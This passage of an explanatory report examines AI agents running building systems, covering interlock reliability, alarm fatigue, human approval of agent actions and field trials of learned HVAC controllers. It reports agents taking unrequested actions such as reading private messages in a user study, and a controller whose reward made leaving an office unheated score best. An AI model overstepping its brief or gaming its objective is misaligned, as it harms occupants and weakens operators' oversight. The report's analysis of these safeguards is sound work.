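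or roughly once in 900 times. Engineers call these common-cause failures. IEC (2026), the International Electrotechnical Commission, lists new requirements on them among the changes in the third edition of IEC 61508-2, the hardware part of its general standard for electronic safety systems.

### How often an interlock may fail

IEC 61508 deals with *functional safety*, the part of safety that depends on a protective system working correctly when something goes wrong. Engineers apply its methods to chemical plants, trains and machinery. Fire alarm codes mostly prescribe equipment and tests instead of a failure probability, so few building interlocks have an official one. The standard's arithmetic is still useful for deciding how far to rely on an interlock when an AI agent gives the commands.

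For a protection that is idle most of the time, the measure is the average probability of dangerous failure on *demand*, which is any occasion when the protection has to act. For one that acts often, it is the average number of dangerous failures per hour. IEC 61508 calls the bands for both measures safety integrity levels (SIL), and the testing company Intertek (2026) lists them.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Fails about once in | Dangerous failures per hour |
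|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to under 0.1 | 10 to 100 demands | 10⁻⁶ to under 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to under 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 demands | 10⁻⁷ to under 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to under 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 demands | 10⁻⁸ to under 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to under 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 demands | 10⁻⁹ to under 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose an agent runs the ventilation in a hospital and, about once a year, commands the extract fan of an isolation room to stop while a patient is inside. An interlock blocks the command, with a failure probability of 0.01, at the better end of SIL 1. The rate of unprotected events is then

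$$1 \text{ demand a year} \times 0.01 = 0.01 \text{ a year}$$

or one in about a hundred years. This is an average, and the first event could come next month. Over 20 years the chance of at least one is about 18%. A hospital group with a hundred such rooms, each with its own yearly mistake, should expect about one unprotected event every year.

### An agent that trips the interlock every month

Now suppose the agent issues that command every month. Multiplying 12 by 0.01 gives 0.12 unprotected events a year, or about one every eight years. But the 0.01 figure is meant for low-demand use. *What Is The Difference Between Low Demand Mode Of Operation And High*, a page from the industrial controls maker Omron, reproduces the IEC's definition of low demand as no more than one demand a year and no more than twice the frequency of proof tests, which are periodic checks for hidden faults. Twelve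 demands a year put the interlock in the high-demand range, where the relevant measure is failures per hour.

The way engineers calculate a figure like 0.01 explains the limit. Suppose the interlock develops a hidden fault once in 50 years on average, a rate of 0.02 a year, and a technician tests it every year. A fault that appears at a random moment lasts six months on average before the test reveals it, so the interlock is out of action for 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.01, of the time. A rare demand has a one in a hundred chance of arriving during such a period.

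With monthly demands, the agent will almost always encounter a hidden fault before the technician finds it. If staff notice that the fan has stopped and repair the interlock, there will be about one unprotected event per fault, or one every 50 years. If nobody notices, the broken interlock will let through about six commands before the annual test, and the long-run average will be 0.12 unprotected events a year, as in the simple multiplication. The hospital's risk is therefore between two and twelve times what it was, although the interlock is the same. The interlock's rate of about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour is still within SIL 1 under the standard. The calculation leaves out wear, which frequent operation may increase.

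A learned controller could repeatedly run up against an interlock without malfunctioning. If its designers left interlock trips out of its score, the best-scoring setting may lie at the edge of what the interlock permits, and the controller will keep returning there. The owner can add a penalty for trips during training, but setting the agent's limits well inside the interlock's is more reliable. It also makes sense to count trips and, after an unexplained one, to hand control to the fallback controller until someone finds the cause.

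### Learned components in safety functions

In 2024 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical national edition. The report offers guidance but sets no requirements, and it notes that mature functional-safety standards did not yet cover AI and that some explicitly forbade it.

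The report sorts uses of AI by how closely they touch a safety function. At Level A the AI runs inside the safety system, and at Level B engineers use it only while developing that system. At Level C it is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. At Level D it has no effect on the safety function, because the designers have separated the two and controlled the AI's behaviour. (The EU AI Act also singles out AI that serves as a safety component, with its own definitions.)

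A ventilation agent can fall under Level C even if it has no part in the fire or safety interlocks. The report's example of Level C is AI that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, and the hospital's agent does this when it trips the interlock every month. To claim Level D, an owner would have to show that the agent is separate from the interlock's wiring and that its limits keep it away from the trip point.

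TR 5469 also divides AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and check Class I technology with existing safety standards. Class II needs extra methods, which engineers can identify, while no known methods are sufficient for Class III. According to the report, deep learning models are expected to fall mostly into Class II or III. A large language model would probably be in Class III today. In the report's example table, Class III has no adequate set of methods at Levels A, B or C. The table also allows learning during operation only at Level D, because a system that keeps learning can drift from the behaviour engineers tested. A controller that keeps learning after installation should therefore be kept separate from any safety function.

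The report describes ways to keep using AI control by surrounding the learned component with conventional protection. One is a fallback controller that takes over when a monitor detects unsafe behaviour. Another is a supervisor, sometimes called a safety cage, that limits the AI's commands to a safe range. Tight limits reduce performance. If the cage lets an agent choose fan speeds only between 68% and 72%, for example, the agent will add little to what the cage could have done alone.

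Fixed limits also work poorly for slow equipment, because the monitor must act while there is still time to recover. For example, a data hall might have to stay below 35°C, warm by 2°C a minute without cooling, and have a backup cooler that takes three minutes to start. The monitor would have to switch to the backup by 29°C. At 34°C the hall would still be within its limit, but the backup could not start in time to keep it there. If the monitor itself uses AI, TR 5469 advises designers to consider how independent it is of the system it watches.

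ISO and IEC are turning this guidance into a technical specification, TS 22440. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes Part 1 as covering requirements for AI within safety functions and for conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled systems. Part 3, which covers examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

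The third edition of IEC 61508 will refer to the same classes. Final voting on Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC (2026) lists a clarification of how AI fits into its scope among the changes. *Standards Development*, from the user group The 61508 Association, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The draft text in *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, from the British standards body BSI, covers Class I software, and Class II only in combination with TS 22440. For Class III, it covers only the hardware the software runs on. If the published edition keeps that wording, it will not cover a language model that decides when to release a fire door.

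## Studies of alarm fatigue and of people supervising automation

Interlocks act only on conditions that someone foresaw. Other problems, such as a chiller slowly losing refrigerant or an agent proposing a poor setpoint, usually go first to a person, who answers an alarm or decides whether to approve a command. Psychologists and safety inspectors have studied both tasks for decades, mostly in laboratories, hospitals, cockpits and refineries. More recently, researchers have tested how well people check the actions of AI agents. Very little of this work involved people who run buildings.

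### Why most alarms about rare faults are false

Suppose a program runs 10,000 checks a day on a building's equipment, and one of those checks concerns a real fault. The program catches 99% of real faults and wrongly fires on 1% of normal checks. Each day it therefore raises about 100 false alarms and one true one. The probability that a given alarm is real is

$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.0001}{0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.0098$$

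or about 1%. A more sensitive program would hardly help. Even if it caught every fault, about 99 alarms in 100 would still be false. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from one check in 100 to one in 10,000 before half the alarms were real. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, noted that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often give mostly false warnings.

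An operator who ignores all of these alarms will be right 99 times in 100, but may still be making an expensive mistake. If a missed fault costs £5,000 and a check costs £10 in staff time, each alarm is worth checking, because ignoring it costs about £49 on average. But if each check takes ten minutes, a day's alarms will take almost 17 hours, so one person will have to leave some unanswered, however conscientious they are.

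### How people respond to unreliable alarms

Psychologists call the loss of response after false alarms the cry-wolf effect. Getty and colleagues studied it in a laboratory simulation of an operator's job and found that people tended to respond more slowly when a larger share of the warnings were false.

People also respond less often when alarms are less reliable. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90% of their participants matched their response rate to the probability that an alarm was true. The other 10% or so answered all of the alarms or none.

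Matching the response rate to the alarms' reliability works badly when the alarms all look alike. If a quarter of them are real and an operator answers a quarter at random, the operator will miss about three-quarters of the real faults. An operator who knows only how reliable the alarms are does better to answer all of them if a missed fault would do enough harm, and to answer none otherwise. In a plant room, though, alarms seldom look alike. An engineer may know that one sensor always gives false alarms in wet weather and that another has never been wrong, and can choose which to answer accordingly. The laboratory results therefore probably predict the direction of an operator's behaviour better than its size.

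### Alarm counts and deaths in hospitals

Hospitals have the best field data, because bedside monitors record every alarm. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) collected all the alarms from five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent on-screen messages, but each bed still averaged 187 audible alarms a day, or about one every eight minutes. Nurse scientists reviewed 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms of six types and judged 88.8% of them false.

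Many of the causes would be familiar to a building engineer. Staff had left alarm limits at values that did not suit the patient. Monitors kept sounding for known, long-standing conditions. They also sounded for events too brief to need treatment, which accounted for 93% of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm. A BMS can behave the same way if its limits are still at the factory setting, or if it reports the same stuck damper every morning. Crowe and colleagues found that faults are very common in air handlers, so many operators probably start work with a long list of old alarms.

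In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours in patients' rooms at a children's hospital. They classed an alarm as actionable if it was correct and led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. By that definition, 87% of the intensive care alarms and 99% of the ward alarms were not actionable. When a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician present, the median time for a nurse to reach the room, or at least look in, was 3.3 minutes in intensive care and 9.8 minutes on the ward. In both places, nurses took longer when the same patient's equipment had produced more nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours.

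Alarm fatigue could explain that pattern, but so could workload, because a nurse with a difficult patient may have both more alarms and less time. The sample was too small to adjust for this. Nurses may also have learned that a particular restless child's monitor usually gave false alarms.

A larger study by the same lead researcher, Bonafide, filmed 38 nurses for 551 hours. Becker's Hospital Review's *Study* reports that only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable and that the adjusted median response took 10.4 minutes. But the nurses responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. Response times rose by 15% with every hour of the shift, which would roughly triple them over eight hours if the increase compounds. Bonafide concluded that years of exposure to useless alarms may matter more than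 exposure in the last two hours. If so, a quiet week after a BMS's alarms are cleaned up may not restore an engineer's trust in them.

Alarm fatigue is linked to deaths, but the link is hard to measure. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died in 2010 after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody on the unit recalled hearing. ECRI Institute (2013), a patient-safety organisation, summarised 98 alarm-related events that hospitals had reported to the Joint Commission, a US accreditation body, over three and a half years. Eighty of the events ended in death. The main contributing factors included missing alarms, wrong settings, sounds that did not carry to every area, and alarms that staff had inappropriately turned off. Fatigue may lead staff to turn alarms off, but it does not explain missing alarms.

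Totals for alarm-related deaths also vary widely by source. *Joint Commission Alert Medical Device Alarm Safety in Hospitals* (2013) cites more than 560 such deaths in a US Food and Drug Administration database over four years. ECRI Institute cites 216 reports of such deaths that manufacturers submitted to the same agency over five and a half years.

These hospital results apply only partly to buildings. A nurse is usually within earshot and can check a patient in seconds, whereas a building engineer may cover several sites and get the alarm by email, and so would probably respond more slowly. But most building faults, other than a loss of cooling in a data hall, develop slowly enough that a ten-minute delay does no harm.

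### Alarm floods at Milford Haven and the limits industry adopted

On 24 July 1994, part of the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales exploded a few hours after a lightning strike disrupted the plant. *The Explosion and Fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (1997), reports that one valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. Liquid therefore built up in a vessel that staff believed was draining. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds.

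Process Engineering's *Managing alarms to eliminate overload* (2002) blamed alarm overload on the safety culture that developed after the Flixborough chemical plant disaster. Alarms are easy to add, and each one can look prudent on its own.

An alarm flood differs from alarm fatigue because it can make operators miss important alarms without years of false ones beforehand. The operators at Milford Haven missed important alarms because one arrived every 2.4 seconds, too fast for anyone to read and act on. A building could have a flood after a dip in the mains supply, when fans, pumps and chillers all trip together and every room then drifts out of range. The operator would see hundreds of true alarms with one cause.

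After the accident, the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) published per-operator benchmarks in *Alarm Systems*, its guide for process plants.

| Situation | Alarm rate | EEMUA's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Normal running, long-term average | More than 1 a minute | Very likely unacceptable |
| | 1 every 2 minutes | Likely too demanding |
| | 1 every 5 minutes | Manageable |
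| | Less than 1 every 10 minutes | Very likely acceptable |
| First 10 minutes after a major upset | More than 100 | Definitely excessive |
| | 20 to 100 | Hard to cope with |
| | Under 10 | Should be manageable |

The rate at Milford Haven was equivalent to 250 alarms in ten minutes. The benchmarks rest more on industrial experience than on experiments, and they assume an operator who sits at a control desk for the whole shift. One alarm every ten minutes is 144 a day. If a building engineer spends five minutes on each, they take 12 hours, on top of repairs, contractors and complaints. An acceptable rate for most buildings must therefore be far lower.

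A low alarm rate also doesn't guarantee that the alarms are worth reading. The program in the earlier example raises about 101 alarms a day, a rate EEMUA would call very likely acceptable, but 100 of them are false.

### False fire alarms

False fire alarms can expose the public to the cry-wolf effect. In *Unwanted Fire Alarms*, a report for NFPA, Ahrens (2011) found that US fire departments answered 16 false alarms for every 10 fires, and 45 for every 10 fires in buildings or other structures. These figures exclude alarms that never reached a fire department, such as those set off by burnt toast and handled by a caretaker.

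*To Prevent "Panic" in an Underground Emergency* (Proulx and Sime, 1991) describes five evacuations of a metro station in Newcastle, England, in which passengers were given different information each time. Passengers took more than eight minutes to start leaving when the only cue was a ringing bell, but started within about a minute and a half when live announcements told them what had happened and where to go. The experiment shows that people wait for an explanation when an alarm comes without one, but it doesn't measure the cry-wolf effect because it did not vary how many false alarms the passengers had heard before.

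An unexplained alarm can delay a building operator as well as a passenger, even though the operator has more training and a duty to respond. An operator who sees "AHU-3 fault" must first find out what is wrong, while "Supply fan 3 has stopped; isolation rooms 4 to 6 are losing negative pressure" explains the problem and why it is urgent. A language-model agent could help by writing messages like the second, provided it gets the cause right.

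False fire alarms also weaken a protection that an AI agent may depend on. If staff disable a detector because it keeps giving false alarms, the fans it should stop will keep following the agent's commands in a real fire.

### What researchers mean by "fatigue"

Studies of alarm fatigue use different measures. Bonafide and colleagues timed nurses' responses, while Ali and Alharbi (2024), in *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units*, gave 216 nurses a questionnaire. The two measures can disagree, because nurses who feel worn out by alarms may still answer them promptly, and others may ignore alarms without feeling worn out.

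Definitions of alarm fatigue also differ. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* defines it as incompetence at identifying or prioritising alarms. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* defines it as a loss of sensitivity that follows repeated or simultaneous alarms. The remedy would be training under the first definition and less exposure to alarms under the second.

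The share of alarms found to be false varies even more. *Coping strategies* cites research in which 15.3% of alarms were false, while Drew and colleagues found 88.8% for their six types. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* describes a count from a children's intensive care unit in which 68% were false and another 26% came from staff handling the patient or equipment.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating "false" and "useless" as the same. In the intensive care unit that Bonafide and colleagues studied, 95.4% of the heart-rate alarms were correct, but only 1.0% needed action. Counting errors would make that monitor look excellent, even though almost none of its alarms were useful. An alarm that reports a dirty air filter at 3 a.m. can likewise be correct but useless. A vendor's claim that its AI has "95% accurate alarms" is therefore little help in deciding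 whether an operator should get up at night to respond to one.

### Supervising automation that usually works

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why supervising automation is harder when it runs well and leaves the supervisor little to do. Designers automate a process partly because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. People must watch for rare failures, although they cannot stay alert for long when almost nothing happens. They must also take over when the automation fails, often in unusual conditions. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice and an understanding of the plant's current state, which takes time to build. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

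Suppose an agent has run a hospital's chillers well for three summers. On the hottest afternoon of the fourth, it starts switching them on and off every few minutes. The engineer has to decide which chillers are safe to restart, in what order and how soon, but has not made those decisions for three years.

In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) measured how well people watch reliable automation. Volunteers used a simplified flight simulator, where they steered, managed fuel and supervised an automatic system meant to detect and fix engine faults. They noticed about 33% of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when its reliability switched between high and low every ten minutes. When supervising was their only task, they noticed nearly all of the failures.

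A building engineer almost always has other tasks, so the lowest figure is probably the most relevant. The simulator's automation also failed far more often than any commercial product could, and people are likely to pay even less attention to a system that fails twice a year. However, the volunteers had seconds to notice each failure, while an engineer often has hours and may learn of the problem from occupants before noticing it.

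Evidence on lost skills comes from other professions. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots could still handle the controls fairly well, but many struggled to track the aircraft's position without the computer's map or to recognise a failed instrument. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) reports on doctors in Poland. Before they began using AI assistance, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies. A few months after, the rate in colonoscopies done without AI had dropped to 22.4%. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain some of the drop.

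If building operators follow the same pattern, they will remember how to turn a switch to "hand" but may lose the ability to judge when to do it. CISA warns of this loss of skill and advises training staff to check an AI's output by other means, such as a separate temperature or vibration sensor, or their own senses. These checks also give staff practice for times when the agent is off.

### Approving an AI agent's actions

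Requiring a person's approval seems to avoid the problem of the idle supervisor, but whether it works depends on how closely people check before approving.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary and seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who decided whether to approve each action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

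Software developers did much worse in a larger experiment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid professional testers used the company's AI coding agent. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% among those who met it early in a session and about 5% among those who had already seen 50 or more requests.

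The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the gap. In Yan's experiment, more than a third of the assistant's actions went too far, and each request described the action in plain language. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command, written as a line of code, among many routine ones. They also knew the project was not their own, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing that manual approval works badly. Still, a building operator who reviews an agent's setpoints is closer to the testers' position, because nearly every request will be harmless.

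If an agent makes 40 proposals a working day and one in 200 is harmful, the operator will see a harmful one about once a week, or 50 times a year. An operator who performed like Yan's participants would let through about 20 of them, compared with 43 for one who performed like Anthropic's testers.

Habitual approval also seems common outside experiments. Anthropic reports that its users approve 97% of permission requests, although most requests are probably safe and should be approved. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review. Even among those who carefully checked most or all of the code the agent wrote, 61% did this.

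Among these developers, 70% of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The 65 who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported doing this more often than the rest, for six of the seven kinds of action. The survey relied on volunteers' own accounts and cannot explain these differences. Heavy users may hear about more incidents and also face more requests. Still, the survey gives little support to the idea that people will take more care because the equipment is dangerous.

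Some people stop looking at requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had set the agent to run without asking, which contributed to the problem. In 31, the request gave the user too little information to judge it, for example by naming a script without showing what the script would do.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information a person needs to review an action may lie outside that action. In a plant room, an agent might ask at 9 a.m. to take one of two cooling pumps out of service for maintenance, then ask at 11 a.m. to switch the other to a low-energy mode. Each request is sensible on its own, and an operator who sees only the second has no reason to refuse it, but approving both may leave a server room with too little cooling.

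### Measured effects of the remedies

The most direct remedy for alarm fatigue is to remove the alarms that nobody needs. *Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units* (Whalen et al., 2014) describes a Boston hospital unit that changed its default limits and stopped sounding alarms that needed no action. Weekly audible alarms fell by 89%, though this count does not show how much faster staff responded to the alarms that remained. A building owner can start the same way, by listing the ten most frequent alarms and asking what staff have done in response to each.

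A short delay removes alarms that would have cleared by themselves. In *Improving Alarm Performance in the Medical Intensive Care Unit Using Delays and Clinical Context*, Görges, Markewitz and Westenskow (2009) estimated from 200 hours of observation that a 19-second delay would have removed 67% of the alarms that staff ignored or that led to nothing useful.

When faults are rare, waiting for a second positive check can greatly increase the share of alarms that are real. If the program in the earlier example needed two positive checks in a row, and its errors were independent, its false-alarm rate would fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. It would still catch 98% of faults, and about half of its alarms would be real. However, errors in buildings are often not independent, because a sensor that has drifted will be wrong on the second check too.

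The delay must also suit the equipment. A ten-minute delay is harmless in an office that is 1°C too warm, but in that time a data hall warming by 2°C a minute would get 20°C hotter.

Ranking alarms helps only if few of them get the top rank. EEMUA's guide suggests giving about 5% of alarms high priority, 15% medium and 80% low. The nurses who answered lethal-rhythm alarms in 1.2 minutes show that people can keep responding quickly to one kind of alarm among thousands of useless ones. This is indirect evidence for ranking, because a lethal rhythm would worry any nurse, whatever its rank.

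Training seems to help less. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual*, nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before they received an alarm-management manual and 46.9% afterwards.

AI can also filter alarms, but every filter that removes false alarms will remove some real ones. Suppose a filter on the same program discards 90% of the false alarms and 5% of the real ones. The operator would then see about 11 alarms a day instead of 101, and one in 12 would be real. The filter is worth having if the share of real alarms the operator answers, among those shown, rises by more than about a twentieth, enough to make up for the faults the filter hides. An operator who used to answer half of the alarms and now answers 60% catches more faults with the filter. One who already answered nearly all of them saves time but misses more faults.

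A filter's mistakes also tend to repeat. A filter that has learned to treat a failing pump's signal as noise will discard it every day, whereas a tired operator who misses it one day may notice it the next. The owner should therefore keep a record of discarded alarms, have someone review a sample, and exempt life-safety alarms from filtering.

AI can filter an agent's commands in the same way. In Anthropic's experiment, an automatic checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. The testers had refused only six of the 116 it missed, so a person checking after it would have caught few more. But the checker was built for software commands, and nobody has shown that it could recognise a harmful damper position. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes.

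It matters whether the checker blocks a command or only asks about it. In one version of Yan's experiment, an AI model reviewed the assistant's actions first and passed all seven unrequested ones to the user. Users approved 46% of them. Another version let people set rules in advance for categories such as spending or deleting. They could have ruled out whole categories, but they chose "ask me" for 81% of the rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. This group blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, the lowest share of the three groups. Blocking an agent's commands to a hospital's isolation rooms outright would protect them much better than asking the night engineer to approve each one.

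When requests do need a person's approval, fewer and more detailed ones are probably better. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of its agent's plans but only 3% of its requests for single actions. The difference suggests that people read the plans, although plans may also contain more to disagree with. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of old and new code were less likely to let through several of the riskier kinds of action. The equivalent for a building might be a single morning request that lists each setpoint's current and proposed values, the rooms it affects and any equipment already out of service.

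An owner can also test the operators who approve an AI agent's proposals. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes regular exercises to check whether staff rely too much on an AI system. In a building, the owner could occasionally add a harmful proposal to the queue, with software blocking it from the equipment even if the operator approves it. Nobody has yet measured whether such drills make operators more careful. Twelve drills are enough to identify an operator who approves everything, but they estimate an operator's catch rate only roughly. An operator who catches nine of the twelve could have a true rate anywhere from about 43% to 95%.

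## Field trials of learned controllers for heating and cooling

People who supervise or approve an AI agent's commands will miss some of the bad ones, so it matters how often the agent produces them. The best evidence of this for learned controllers comes from trials in working buildings. The best-documented trials took place in data centres, chiller plants and homes, and the people who built each controller generally ran its trial too.

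### How a learned controller picks a setpoint

The designers of a reinforcement-learning controller decide what it observes, what it can command (its actions) and how to score the result (its reward). In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) describe a controller for chiller plants, which make the cold water that cools large buildings. The team came from Google, its AI laboratory DeepMind and the equipment maker Trane. Every five minutes, the controller takes in 50 readings, such as water temperatures and flow rates, and sets 12 commands, including each chiller's target water temperature and the number of pumps to run. Its reward is the negative of the plant's energy use over those five minutes.

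A controller rewarded only for saving energy would do best by switching the chiller plant off. Designers therefore have to account for comfort, either by adding a penalty for discomfort to the reward or by limiting what the controller may do.

### When an unheated building scores best

With a penalty, the score for a day is again −(*E* + λ*D*). Here *E* is energy in kilowatt-hours, *D* is discomfort in degree-hours (degrees below the comfort limit, multiplied by hours), and λ is the weight on discomfort. Suppose an office should be at 20°C or more for eight hours, and would sit at 15°C with the heating off.

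| Choice | Energy (kWh) | Discomfort (degree-hours) | Score if λ = 0.5 | Score if λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold 20°C | 40 | 0 | −40 | −40 |
| Hold 18°C | 24 | 16 | −32 | −56 |
| No heating | 0 | 40 | −20 | −80 |

With a weight of 0.5, the controller gets its best score by leaving everyone at 15°C, even though nothing has malfunctioned. The best choice changes at a weight of 1, where all three choices score −40.

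If the office has a heat pump, the controller is most likely to stop heating on the coldest days, because a heat pump needs more electricity for each unit of heat as the outside air gets colder. If a cold spell raises that amount by half, the tipping point moves from 1 to 1.5, so a controller with a weight of 1.2 would heat the office through an ordinary winter but stop during the cold spell. Mulayim and colleagues saw a milder version of this in their Indiana house. On a cold day, their learned controller kept the rooms one to two degrees below the temperatures the occupants had chosen, which the team attributed to how its objective weighed energy against comfort.

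Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, tested twelve weights for discomfort in the reward, using a simulated Belgian house with a heat pump. At the lowest weights, not heating at all scored best. Discomfort over the two-week tests then came to 2,390 degree-hours, or about 7°C outside the comfort band when averaged over all hours. Above a weight of about 0.4, energy use changed only slowly as the weight increased. Researchers often set such weights by trial. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a review of 79 studies that found 68 reward designs with weights chosen this way.

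### Penalties and hard limits

Mulayim and colleagues put a fixed rule after their learned controller that blocked any setpoint below 17°C. Because this was a hard constraint rather than a penalty in the controller's score, the system could not choose 16°C however much energy that would save. The rule limited only the setpoint, so a house could still get colder than 17°C if its heat pump was too small or broke down.

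Luo and colleagues treated the two kinds of limit differently. Their controller had 59 constraints on its commands, which the software could always obey, and 24 on measurements such as water temperature, which depended on predicting what the plant would do. Ten neural networks made each prediction. The controller kept a command only if

$$\mu + \sigma \le u$$

where μ is the networks' average prediction, σ is the spread between them and *u* is the upper limit. Suppose the supply water must stay at or below 7.2°C. A command with an average prediction of 7.0°C and a spread of 0.1°C passes, at 7.1°C. One with an average of 6.9°C and a spread of 0.5°C comes to 7.4°C, and the controller discards it even though its predicted temperature is lower. From the commands that remained, out of as many as 100,000 candidates, the controller usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, again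 allowing for the spread.

A learned controller described as "hard-constrained" can still violate its limits. Liebeskind and colleagues trained their hard-constrained controllers by raising the penalty weight for as long as violations continued. Some simulated runs started outside the comfort band, so violations never reached zero and the weight always rose to its ceiling of 100. These controllers used about 30% more energy than those with the largest ordinary weight and still left 7 to 13 degree-hours of discomfort, compared with 59 for the conventional controller. Owners told that an agent has hard limits should ask what it does when it cannot meet them.

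### From advice to direct control at Google

In 2016, Google and DeepMind began with a system that recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres. Operators checked the settings and entered them. Evans and Gao reported a 40% cut in cooling energy, though *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes later criticism that the claim lacked peer review and reproducibility.

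*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators prompted the move from recommendations to direct control. The operators had learned some useful habits from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but following the advice took too much effort and supervision. By 2018 the system was sending its commands directly. Every five minutes, software in the cloud took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible commands and picked the most efficient set that met the operators' safety limits. The control system on site checked the commands against its own limits before applying them.

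Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. Two act before a command takes effect: the software discards commands in which it has low confidence, and both the cloud and the site verify the rest. Two more run all the time, namely monitoring for breaches of the safety limits and constant communication between the cloud and the plant. The other four deal with leaving AI control:

- automatic failover to a neutral state after a breach
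- a smooth transfer, so that the equipment does not change suddenly
- conventional rules on site as a backup
- a human override that outranks any AI command

Google also limited the system to a narrower operating range than it could have, accepting smaller savings in return. The improvement in energy used per unit of cooling still grew from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later. The comparison was with the sites' own past performance, so changes in weather or equipment may account for part of the improvement. Gamble and Gao don't report how many failovers or overrides occurred, and those counts would be more useful than the savings for judging the safety mechanisms.

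Sources disagree about whether this was reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as such without a public primary source, whereas Luo and colleagues describe their own reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres. The label matters little to an operator, because a trained model's predictions determine how the chillers run either way.

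### Alternate days at two chiller plants

The trial by Luo and colleagues made a better comparison, using two cooling plants. One served several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, the learned controller and the conventional rules ran the plant on alternate days, so both operated under similar weather and demand. The team excluded the first two hours after each change of control and compared only hours with similar outdoor conditions and cooling load. The learned controller used about 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less at the complex. Engineers had tuned the conventional rules beforehand, so the savings might be larger when compared with a typical plant.

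The plant accepted the controller's commands only after a BMS operator had turned on a switch. Control returned automatically to the conventional rules if the controller broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or failed to produce a command. Google or Trane could also switch the controller off by hand. It could not resume until Trane turned the switch on again, a lockout that an expiring override does not provide.

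The controller kept measurements within their limits most of the time, about as often as the conventional rules did. Specifying the limits was harder. Facility managers could easily say whether a given situation was unacceptable, but they had never had to list every unacceptable situation in advance. Some limits were so tight that the conventional rules broke them too. Others conflicted, which sometimes left no permissible command, and engineers had to work out which limits to relax.

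To avoid wear, a chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, but the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The team therefore wrote ordinary rules to decide how many chillers should run, and left the remaining settings to the learned part of the controller.

### Later trials in data centres and a house

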